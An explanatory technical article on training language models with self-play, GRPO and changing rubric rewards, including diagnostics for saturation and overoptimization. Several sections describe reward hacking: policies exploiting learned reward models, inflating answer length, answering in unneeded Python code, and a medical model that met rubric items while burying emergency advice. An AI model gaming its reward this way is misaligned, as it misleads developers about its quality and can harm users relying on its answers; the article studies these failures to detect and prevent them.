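# Self-play with several changing reward criteria, in place of fixed correctness rewards, for language models

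## How language models learn from scores, and what self-play adds

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text makes it fluent and gives it considerable knowledge, but does not make it answer questions reliably. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, some procedure scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In most such training, the scoring procedure stays the same throughout, even as the model's answers change.

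Self-play is any training in which copies or roles of one model produce the tasks, answers or scores it learns from. A model may set problems for itself or grade its own attempts. In the most recent versions, it also writes the grading criteria, and writes new ones as its answers change. The benefits and drawbacks of self-play depend on how a model learns from scores.

### One question, several answers

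The model being trained, which produces the answers, is called the policy. It picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. If asked for 17 × 24 four times, it might return 408, 398, 418 and 398. A checker that has the correct product would give these answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Much of the recent self-play work turns such rewards into learning by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question. If r_i is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

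A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For the four answers above, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the larger adjustment. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is called advantage collapse.

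To keep the policy from changing too much, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before the training. In practice, the groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, over about 144,000 mathematics questions, to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups are large because a GRPO advantage depends entirely on comparing an answer with the others in its group, and more answers make the comparison better.

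Because the advantage is relative, the best of four poor essays still receives a positive one. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces any muddled steps in it. It is also unclear whether the procedure teaches a model to do anything it could not already do. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training made the majority vote over many answers more accurate but did not improve the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper's interpretation is that training made correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce. This result comes from one model on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, so it hardly settles the matter, but it is a reason for caution about any claim that a model has "taught itself" something.

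### Where the score comes from

Nothing in the formula depends on the origin of r_i, and three sources are in common use.

The oldest of them is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to give any answer a single number. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it takes considerable labour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, thanks some forty labellers by name. In the standard version, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues describe it in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy against it, so the frozen model's quality limits what the policy can learn. Reward models also tend to score answers on superficial features, such as length and formatting. *DeepSeekMath* noted that an old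 reward model might no longer suffice once the policy had changed, and tried retraining it on the policy's newer answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in. Two rounds of this improved results, the first more than the second.

A correctness reward gives a fixed score to a verifiably correct answer and zero to any other. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the approach its usual name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, kept the training objective used with human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer. This check takes little compute and is much harder to exploit than a reward model, but it can't score essays or medical advice, which have no checkable answer. Even in mathematics, it measures only the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a pass-or-fail reward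 carries no information about the quality of the reasoning behind a correct result.

Rubrics fall between these two. A criterion is one written requirement that an answer can meet or fail, and a rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one task. For a question about sudden chest pain, a criterion with a high weight might require the answer to recommend emergency care, and one with a low weight might require it to avoid unexplained jargon. A judge, usually another language model, marks the answer on each criterion, and the marks combine into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a correctness reward is a rubric with one criterion.

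In these experiments, the rubric for each question was completed before training and did not change as the answers did. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. GRPO then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 answers per question, with a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, as the judge. A policy trained this way on about 3,500 prompts scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The result was 23.9% when the judge scored answers out of ten without a rubric, and 32.0% when the models wrote rubrics without seeing a reference answer, so the reference answers helped beyond the checklist format. In the main comparison, gpt-4o-mini both rewarded the policies during training and graded them afterwards, so some of the improvement may be adaptation to that grader.

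### From board games to language models

Self-play became famous through games. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, initially learned from databases of games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself (*Learning to Play*, 2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to three games with a program called AlphaZero, which started from random moves and was given only the rules. Each game ended with a score of −1, 0 or +1 under those rules, and training adjusted the program's neural network to predict that score and to imitate the moves its search had favored. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games in their match.

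AlphaZero's scoring rule never changed and did not need to, because winning is the goal of a chess program and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so winning stays hard at every skill level. A language model trained on a fixed set of questions has no such opponent, and as it improves, more of its answers pass the same check. Language also has no rules that determine which of two essays wins. Attempts to apply self-play to language models have therefore had to find a substitute for the opponent or the rules, and usually for both.

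In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a model's previous version as its opponent. In their method, SPIN, the old version answers prompts for which good answers already exist. Training then pushes the new version to favour the existing answers over the old version's, and the new version becomes the opponent for the next round. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, but the gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and then towards zero. The researchers prove that the process stops when the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the existing answers, and they acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance. They describe the existing answers as human data, but the dialogues in their experiment came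 from OpenAI's models, so the limit was the level of another language model.

Yuan and colleagues used no target answers and had the model judge its own answers during training. The model, built on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five, following a prompt that gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The next version learned to prefer the best answer to the worst through direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Over three versions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as grader, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, although no further examples of judging were added to the training. Some of the gain in win rate may be due to length, since the average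 answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters and graders tend to favour long answers. Mathematics benefited least, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this as a weakness of self-rewarding methods generally.

The five-point scoring prompt stayed fixed throughout, as did the separate model that supplied new prompts. The wording of the five criteria mattered a great deal. Before settling on a scale that adds up points, Yuan and colleagues tried one that describes five grades of quality. With the same model as judge, agreement with human rankings was 65.1% on the additive scale and 26.6% on the other. Because the wording has such a large effect and was chosen once, by hand, before training, it is an obvious candidate for something that might be learned or revised.

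*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argued that the judge needs to improve along with the policy. Otherwise, training will soon lead to saturation, where nearly all answers satisfy the reward, or to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. The model therefore took a third role as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgements of the same answer, and the winning judgements became training data for judging. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its length-corrected win rate on the same benchmark from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with an equivalent length control. This advantage looks less solid when the iterations are compared, because it was only 0.6 points after the third and nearly all of it appeared in the fourth, when training no longer included any judging data. The five-point rubric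 was again fixed, and the meta-judge used the same rubric to decide which judgement was more accurate.

In 2025, systems returned to correctness as the reward and let the model generate the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the model writes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program to find the true output, and the model, now as solver, has to predict that output. Other puzzles hide the input or the program. The solver is rewarded for correctness. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved seven times in eight earns 0.125. This restores something like the ever-improving opponent of chess self-play.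 Models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on the paper's combined average of coding and mathematics. The researchers set the interpreter, the puzzle types and the rule that only a correct result counts, and these did not change during training.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the interpreter. A challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them start as copies of one model and take turns training, each frozen while the other trains. With no outside source of answers, the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts give that answer. The reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, minus a penalty for repeating questions. On their project page, Huang and colleagues report that three iterations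 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning by 3.81 points.

R-Zero rewards the solver for answers treated as correct, but nothing outside the model checks whether they are, so a solver that consistently makes the same mistake will be rewarded for it. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on R-Zero, found that both R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* often stop improving early and sometimes get worse. They attribute this to self-reinforcing errors and a narrowing range of questions. In their rerun, R-Zero raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks from 49.9 to 53.7. A version that mixed in about 11,600 human-labelled examples reached 56.7, but it also selected the solver's training questions differently, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels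 alone.

### Which parts may change

Four parts are enough to describe these systems and the ones that followed. The policy produces answers, a criteria writer produces the rubric, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The fourth part, an anchor, is anything that stays fixed or comes from outside the system, such as known answers, expert rubrics or a frozen judge, and is meant to stop the criteria from drifting.

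Training always updates the policy. The early systems had no criteria writer, so people wrote the five-point prompt, or the rule for matching answers, before the run began. A model that takes over this work does not have to be trained, because a frozen writer can still produce new criteria by reading the policy's latest answers. If the training run updates both the writer and the policy, so that each adapts to the other, the process is usually called co-evolution.

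A judge can be frozen or trained. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions about long documents, answers them and verifies the answers. The verifier earns rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own repeated verdicts. Because consistent verdicts can still be wrong, *SPELL* also uses a simple text-matching check. *J-Zero* (2026) likewise includes the judge in the training loop with the challenger and solver. When all the roles share one set of parameters, the judge changes even if nobody trains it to judge, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. Keeping the judge fixed then requires a separate saved copy.

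The anchor must stay reliable for the whole run, and keeping it fixed does not guarantee that. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write difficult instructions and respond to them, with a fixed reward model scoring the results. With one particular reward model, the policy learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code didn't help. They fixed this by adding a second score, from a frozen copy of the original model applying seven written criteria, and reported that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The measured benefit was small. In their main test, which used a 3-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, the win rate over the starting model was 40.6% with the extra score and 40.1% without it.

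## Checking whether a fixed reward still teaches the model anything

New criteria take computing time and add another way for training to go wrong, so it makes sense to check first that the fixed reward has failed. It can fail in three ways as the policy changes. The first is saturation, where nearly every answer satisfies the reward, and this is the only failure visible in the reward figures themselves. The second is underdetermination, where good and bad reasoning reach the same answer and earn the same score. The third is exploitation, where the policy moves towards answers unlike those used to build the scorer, and the scores stop tracking quality.

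### Saturation

Suppose the policy passes a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All G answers in a group pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of advantage collapse, in which the group teaches nothing, is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a group of eight and a pass rate of 50%, this is 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. At a pass rate of 95% it is about 66%, and at 99% about 92%. Larger groups postpone the problem, but each extra answer takes computing time. Using several criteria also postpones it, as the last column shows.

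| Pass rate (per criterion in the last column) | One check, 8 answers | One check, 64 answers | Four independent criteria, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% | 72% |

At a pass rate of 95%, all eight answers get the same mark on any one criterion 66% of the time. If the four criteria are independent, the answers get the same marks on all of them 0.66⁴, or about 19%, of the time. In the other 81% of groups, at least one answer differs from the rest on at least one criterion, and the totals almost always differ too. If the same weak answers miss all four criteria, the 19% rises back to 66%. Rubrics also saturate eventually, as the 99% row shows.

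GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward can produce as large an advantage as a big one. If one answer in eight misses a criterion worth 5% of the total and the rest meet everything, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer under a pass-or-fail reward. A judge's mistake on a minor criterion can therefore produce a full-sized update. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward, each correct answer has a weight of √(wrong answers / correct answers), so a single success among eight gets +2.65 whether it came from skill or luck.

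Averaged over many groups, a question's influence fades more smoothly as its pass rate approaches 100%. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. For a pass-or-fail check with pass rate p, this is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.50 at 50% to 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. GRPO therefore automatically gives the most weight to questions at the edge of the policy's ability, as long as the training set still has some.

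Saturation is easy to log because GRPO already computes the spread of rewards in each group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the share of groups in each batch whose rewards have no spread. In the paper's mathematics runs, with groups of eight and models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this share averaged between 28% and 45%, while the loss and accuracy curves looked normal. Across 245 configurations, the share in the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. This correlation is poor evidence of how much the collapse itself lowers accuracy, because the configurations differed in model size and question difficulty, and a weak model both collapses more often and finishes with a lower score.

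A single collapse rate also combines groups that are all correct with groups that are all wrong. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 15.2% of groups were all correct and 24.8% were all wrong. Only the all-correct groups reflect saturation, since the all-wrong groups came from questions that were too hard. Saturation appears as a rising share of all-correct groups, with the average reward close to its maximum. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained models to operate phone apps, found that groups with equal rewards persisted throughout training and that their share tended to rise, but both all-success and all-failure groups contributed.

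### Underdetermination

A pupil can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16 or by crossing out the two sixes. Crossing out digits is not a valid method, and on 12/24 it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, but a check on the final answer to 16/64 rewards both methods equally. In a GRPO group that also contains wrong answers, training reinforces the bad method as strongly as the good one.

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, object to rewarding correctness alone mainly because optimization can drift towards shortcuts and brittle strategies when nothing in the reward favours sound reasoning over a lucky route. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much this limits performance. They compared a policy rewarded only for correct answers with one also rewarded for meeting criteria about its reasoning. Averaged over seven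 benchmarks, the extra criteria added about 1.3 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.9 for one with 4 billion. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the larger model gained 2.7 points, which is less than one of the 30 questions, and the smaller model gained nothing. On these benchmarks, rewarding correctness alone had already produced most of the available improvement.

No statistic computed from the reward can detect underdetermination, because sound and unsound answers receive the same reward. The average reward can rise and the spread of rewards within groups can look healthy while the reasoning gets worse. Detecting the problem requires reading or separately grading a sample of the answers that passed, or testing the policy on altered questions where shortcuts fail. If a policy keeps improving on its training questions but not on altered versions, it is probably relying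 on something other than the intended method.

### Exploitation

The classic measurements of exploitation date from when rewards usually came from models trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy optimizes such a model too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to evaluate the policy's answers. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

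They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1. Past that point, further training makes the answers worse by the gold standard while the logged reward still improves. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the curve was d(α − βd). This peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it on values up to 60,000.

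With larger proxies, β was smaller, so the gold score declined later. The usual KL penalty on distance from the starting policy worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. They attribute the decline mainly to the change in the answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy eventually writes answers longer than any in that data, and at that point extra length no longer helps.

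If this explanation is right, refreshing the scorer should help. If developers retrain the proxy k times at equal distances along the way, the formula predicts a final gold score higher by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each refresh, and Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to others. The formula also predicts that refreshing won't reduce errors already included in α, such as random noise in the proxy's scores. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the curves don't measure any gap between its preferences and people's.

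Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes it in methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

More preference data doesn't help much either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain scales roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. At this rate, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. The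 proof assumes that pairs are chosen without information about the answers' quality, so it leaves open whether fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers would do better.

Reward exploitation looks like success in a training log because the reward rises, rewards still vary well within each group, and the policy moves further from its starting point. The only warning sign is a second quality measure, not used in training, that levels off or falls while the reward keeps rising.

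### A strong reward model that trained a weak policy

A more recent paper, *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that trains a model to write its own rubrics. It compares several rewards by training the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, for 500 steps against each. One of these, the reward model Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer ranks good answers above bad ones. The rubrics from *EVOLM*'s own method, applied by a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, scored 46.0%. Yet the policy trained against Skywork-RM-V2 was the weakest, averaging 59.7% on twelve benchmarks, while policies trained with rubrics averaged between 66.7% and 69.3%.

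This is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee a useful training reward. The reason is less certain. Li and colleagues describe the result as consistent with overoptimization, but their main comparison gives only final scores, so it doesn't show whether the weak policy improved and then declined, as on the 2022 curves, or learned little. The table also omits the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the reward model made the policy worse or just helped it less.

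The gap varied widely between benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the policy trained against the reward model came within 0.2 points of the policy with the best average score. It scored 47.9% on the programming test HumanEval+, compared with 86.2% for the other policy, and 56.4% on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, compared with 82.3%. These two tests account for more than half of the 9.6-point difference in the averages. HumanEval+ scores ranged from 58.7% to 86.2% among the rubric methods, so a large difference on that test may not mean much.

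The comparison used one reward model, one policy and one very light KL penalty. Stopping earlier or using a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is also much better evidence for written criteria than for changing ones. GPT-4.1 rubrics that did not change as the policy trained gave 66.7%, and a version of the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues gave 67.5%. Seven or eight of the 9.6 points therefore came without training the criteria writer.

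### The case for keeping correctness

The overoptimization curves describe learned approximations of quality. But if the developer wants correctness, a check against a known answer stays accurate however much the policy changes, because 17 × 24 is always 408. Saturation then means only that the policy has mastered the questions, and the obvious solution is to use harder ones. New criteria would replace a reliable measure with a less reliable one just to make up for a shortage of hard questions.

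The best evidence for this argument comes from formal mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a compiler checks every step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran agents based on Google's Gemini models on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The agents solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. They also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The study tested search rather than training, although one of the agents' tools, AlphaProof, had learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning. The same fixed check works for school exercises and for problems that have been open for decades, and with nine of 353 problems solved, it is far from saturated. Lean also removes the worst of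 underdetermination, since the compiler rejects invalid steps.

A pass-or-fail check can't rank two failed proofs, so the full agent used a cheaper model to rank partial proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. But a basic agent without these rankings or AlphaProof also solved all nine problems, though it cost more on the harder ones. This comparison covered only problems the full agent had already solved. The rankings could also be misleading. On failed problems, many of the highest-ranked partial proofs had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step, and some relied on published results that did not exist. Lean would not accept any of these as a finished proof, but a policy trained on the rankings alone might have learned to produce more of them.

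A fixed check can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In two of the Erdős problems, the formal statement used the wrong notion of density, and the agent proved something nobody had meant to ask. After the researchers corrected the wording, it solved the intended versions too.

Training runs also support this case, though less dramatically. Researchers usually choose questions by how often the policy currently passes them. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept only questions with pass rates between 20% and 80%. The policy in training continued to fail about half the time, while saved versions from before and after training both scored lower on later batches than on earlier ones. The questions themselves had therefore become harder, although the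 reward had not changed.

He and colleagues compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model, again with a fixed correctness reward. Ordinary GRPO reached 65.0% on MATH. Dropping the groups with equal rewards gave 67.1%, and replacing them with newly sampled ones gave 68.3% but took 1.8 times as much compute to generate answers. Their own method scored highest, at 74.1%. It adds artificial reward values when calculating the mean and standard deviation, so that groups with only correct answers get positive advantages and groups with only wrong answers get negative ones. The size of the gain is notable because the method can't distinguish a better correct answer from a worse one. However, the same model scored 86.3% on the easier GSM8K benchmark before training and no more than 69.7% after training with any of these methods, so something in the set-up was greatly lowering its performance.

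Adding very hard questions can also make training less effective. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), easy and medium questions together trained better policies than the full dataset because very hard questions diluted the signal. *DARE* (2026) most often samples questions with pass rates around 50%, but keeps some easy and hard ones to reduce the risk that the policy forgets what it has mastered. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) screened questions once, before training, because this takes less compute than continual resampling, but those pass rates become outdated as the policy improves.

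The exact selection method may matter less than these differences suggest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) estimated pass rates for 1,023 training questions and calculated that only about 516 would yield a useful group of eight attempts in one pass through the data. Yet in 25 training runs, five for each of five ways of removing questions by difficulty, an unstable definition of difficulty could greatly change which questions stayed without necessarily changing final accuracy much.

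For tasks with checkable answers, this is a strong case for changing the questions before the criteria. The case is weaker when suitable harder questions run out, when the reasoning matters as well as the answer, and above all when no check exists. The two changes can also be combined. Li and colleagues change their criteria, but they also discard groups of responses with equal scores and keep sampling until they have 64 questions whose responses differ in score.

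### Deciding whether to change the tasks or the criteria

A developer can find out which change is needed with a few hundred training questions, an earlier checkpoint of the policy, and two graders who are not involved in the reward. Human graders are best, but models from other developers can also work.

1. Sample eight answers per question from the current policy, and count the groups that all pass, all fail or are mixed. If most fail, check that the answer key or rubric is right. If it is, the policy needs easier questions.

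2. If most pass, check whether the answers in a group actually differ. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, point out that equal scores can come either from a rubric that fails to discriminate or from answers that are nearly identical. They measure variety by the share of distinct three-token sequences and by a numerical comparison of meaning. If the answers are near-copies, new criteria have nothing to separate, and the policy needs different questions or more varied sampling.

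3. If the answers do differ, give both graders the same 100 pairs of passing answers, matched for length, and ask which answer in each pair is better. For a mathematics problem, they should judge only whether the reasoning is sound. Two graders choosing at random would agree on about 50 pairs, and on 60 or more less than 3% of the time. Agreement at that level means the reward is missing a real difference in quality, so the criteria need changing. Agreement near 50 suggests that these questions have little left to teach, so the tasks do.

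4. In the mixed groups, compare the reward's preferences with the graders', for both the current policy and the earlier one. If agreement has fallen while the average reward has risen, the policy is exploiting the scorer. Harder questions won't fix that. The criteria need repair, or training should have stopped sooner.

If the results conflict, the developer can start two short runs from the same saved policy and compare them on a test that neither run uses as a reward. One run uses harder questions with the old criteria, and the other uses the old questions with new criteria. Differences of a point or two can easily be chance, so the developer needs to repeat each run with several random seeds.

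## Splitting the reward into criteria and drawing new ones from current answers

If the tests show that the criteria need changing, the developer has to write new ones and decide how to combine the verdicts, because GRPO needs one number for each answer. The formula matters as much as the wording of the criteria, since one formula can favour the worse of two answers when another would favour the better one from the same verdicts.

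### From verdicts to one number

The usual formula is a weighted average. For each criterion j, the judge returns c_j = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also included pitfalls, with a weight of 0.9, and worded them as mistakes to avoid, so an answer earned the 0.9 by not making the mistake.

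A fault can carry a negative weight instead. In *RAR^2* (2026), faults reduce the numerator, but the denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For any one question, each formula is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. Clipping negative scores to 0 does make a difference, because an answer with one serious fault can then tie with an answer that has five.

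It is easy to give a criterion's weight the wrong sign. In a sample chemistry rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, the requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds has a weight of −1, so a judge that marks it as met would penalize a correct answer. Their experiments replaced such numbers with the category weights, which solves the problem only if every pitfall criterion describes something a good answer does. One pitfall in their medical sample describes a fault instead, beginning "Does not mention the risks". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, cites a result in which negated rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm.

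Some judges return a confidence score for each criterion instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can then affect the reward unequally. If a judge typically gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion and 0.6 or 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the second, even though the judge tells good from bad correctly on both.

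Instead of adding up verdicts, a developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with a scale of one to ten, and it gave their best results overall, including the 35.9% on HealthBench. In a separate comparison, a policy trained using rubrics without category labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with the labels, so the judge seems to have needed little help deciding what was important. However, an overall rating doesn't record which criteria an answer failed, so a developer can't see when every answer has begun to meet a particular criterion.

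### How the formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. Answer A contains only that advice. Answer B is a long, friendly guide to managing a fever at home that leaves out the need to seek care.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
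| Tells the parent to get medical care now | Met | Missed | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lists warning signs | Missed | Met | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | Missed | Met | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gives advice on feeding and fluids | Missed | Met | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the first weights, A scores 1.0/2.7, or 0.37, and B scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. With the second, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.46. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap. The first weights would therefore train the policy to leave out the one piece of advice that matters.

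A wins whenever the weight of the first criterion exceeds 1.7, the combined weight of the others. Adding ten more optional criteria, all easy to meet, would raise that threshold to 4.7. Any method that keeps adding criteria during training therefore makes the essential ones count for less, unless it also raises their weights.

A veto avoids this. If missing the first criterion sets the reward to zero, A wins by 0.37 to 0 with the first weights and would still win if the rubric had fifty more criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a veto when an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) applies one only to criteria written to stop reward hacking. But if the policy can't yet meet a criterion with a veto, every answer in the group scores zero and GRPO provides no learning signal. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026)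 is more gradual. It uses a graph of which criteria depend on which others, so an answer can, for example, lose credit for justifying a dose if the dose is wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the formula can matter in training. The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the ordinary weighted sum. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which are similar to those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Its answers became four times as long, and one didn't mention calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in.

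They then repeated the training with identically worded criteria and changed only the formula. Sorting the criteria into a few groups, each counted only if the answer met everything in it, gave 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. One overall rating gave 36.7. The paper's own method, which rewrites each group as a single requirement with a condition that voids it, gave 36.8. Changing the weights gave 25.3, no better than the original, perhaps because no moderate change can outweigh a long list of easy criteria. Every version stayed well below the untrained model, so the formula explains only part of the damage. A language model graded the answers on both measures, but the ranking hardly changed with a second grader from another developer.

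The same researchers also describe a test that can be run on a rubric before training on it. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase made.

### Whether several criteria are harder to game than one

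With four criteria, an answer that meets none of them gets full marks only if the policy fools the judge on all four. If a trick works on each criterion one time in ten, independently, it works on all four one time in 10,000. This protects a reward that requires every criterion to hold. A weighted sum scores each criterion separately, so the policy still gets a tenth of the points on average, however many criteria there are. With more criteria, though, any single mistake by the judge matters less.

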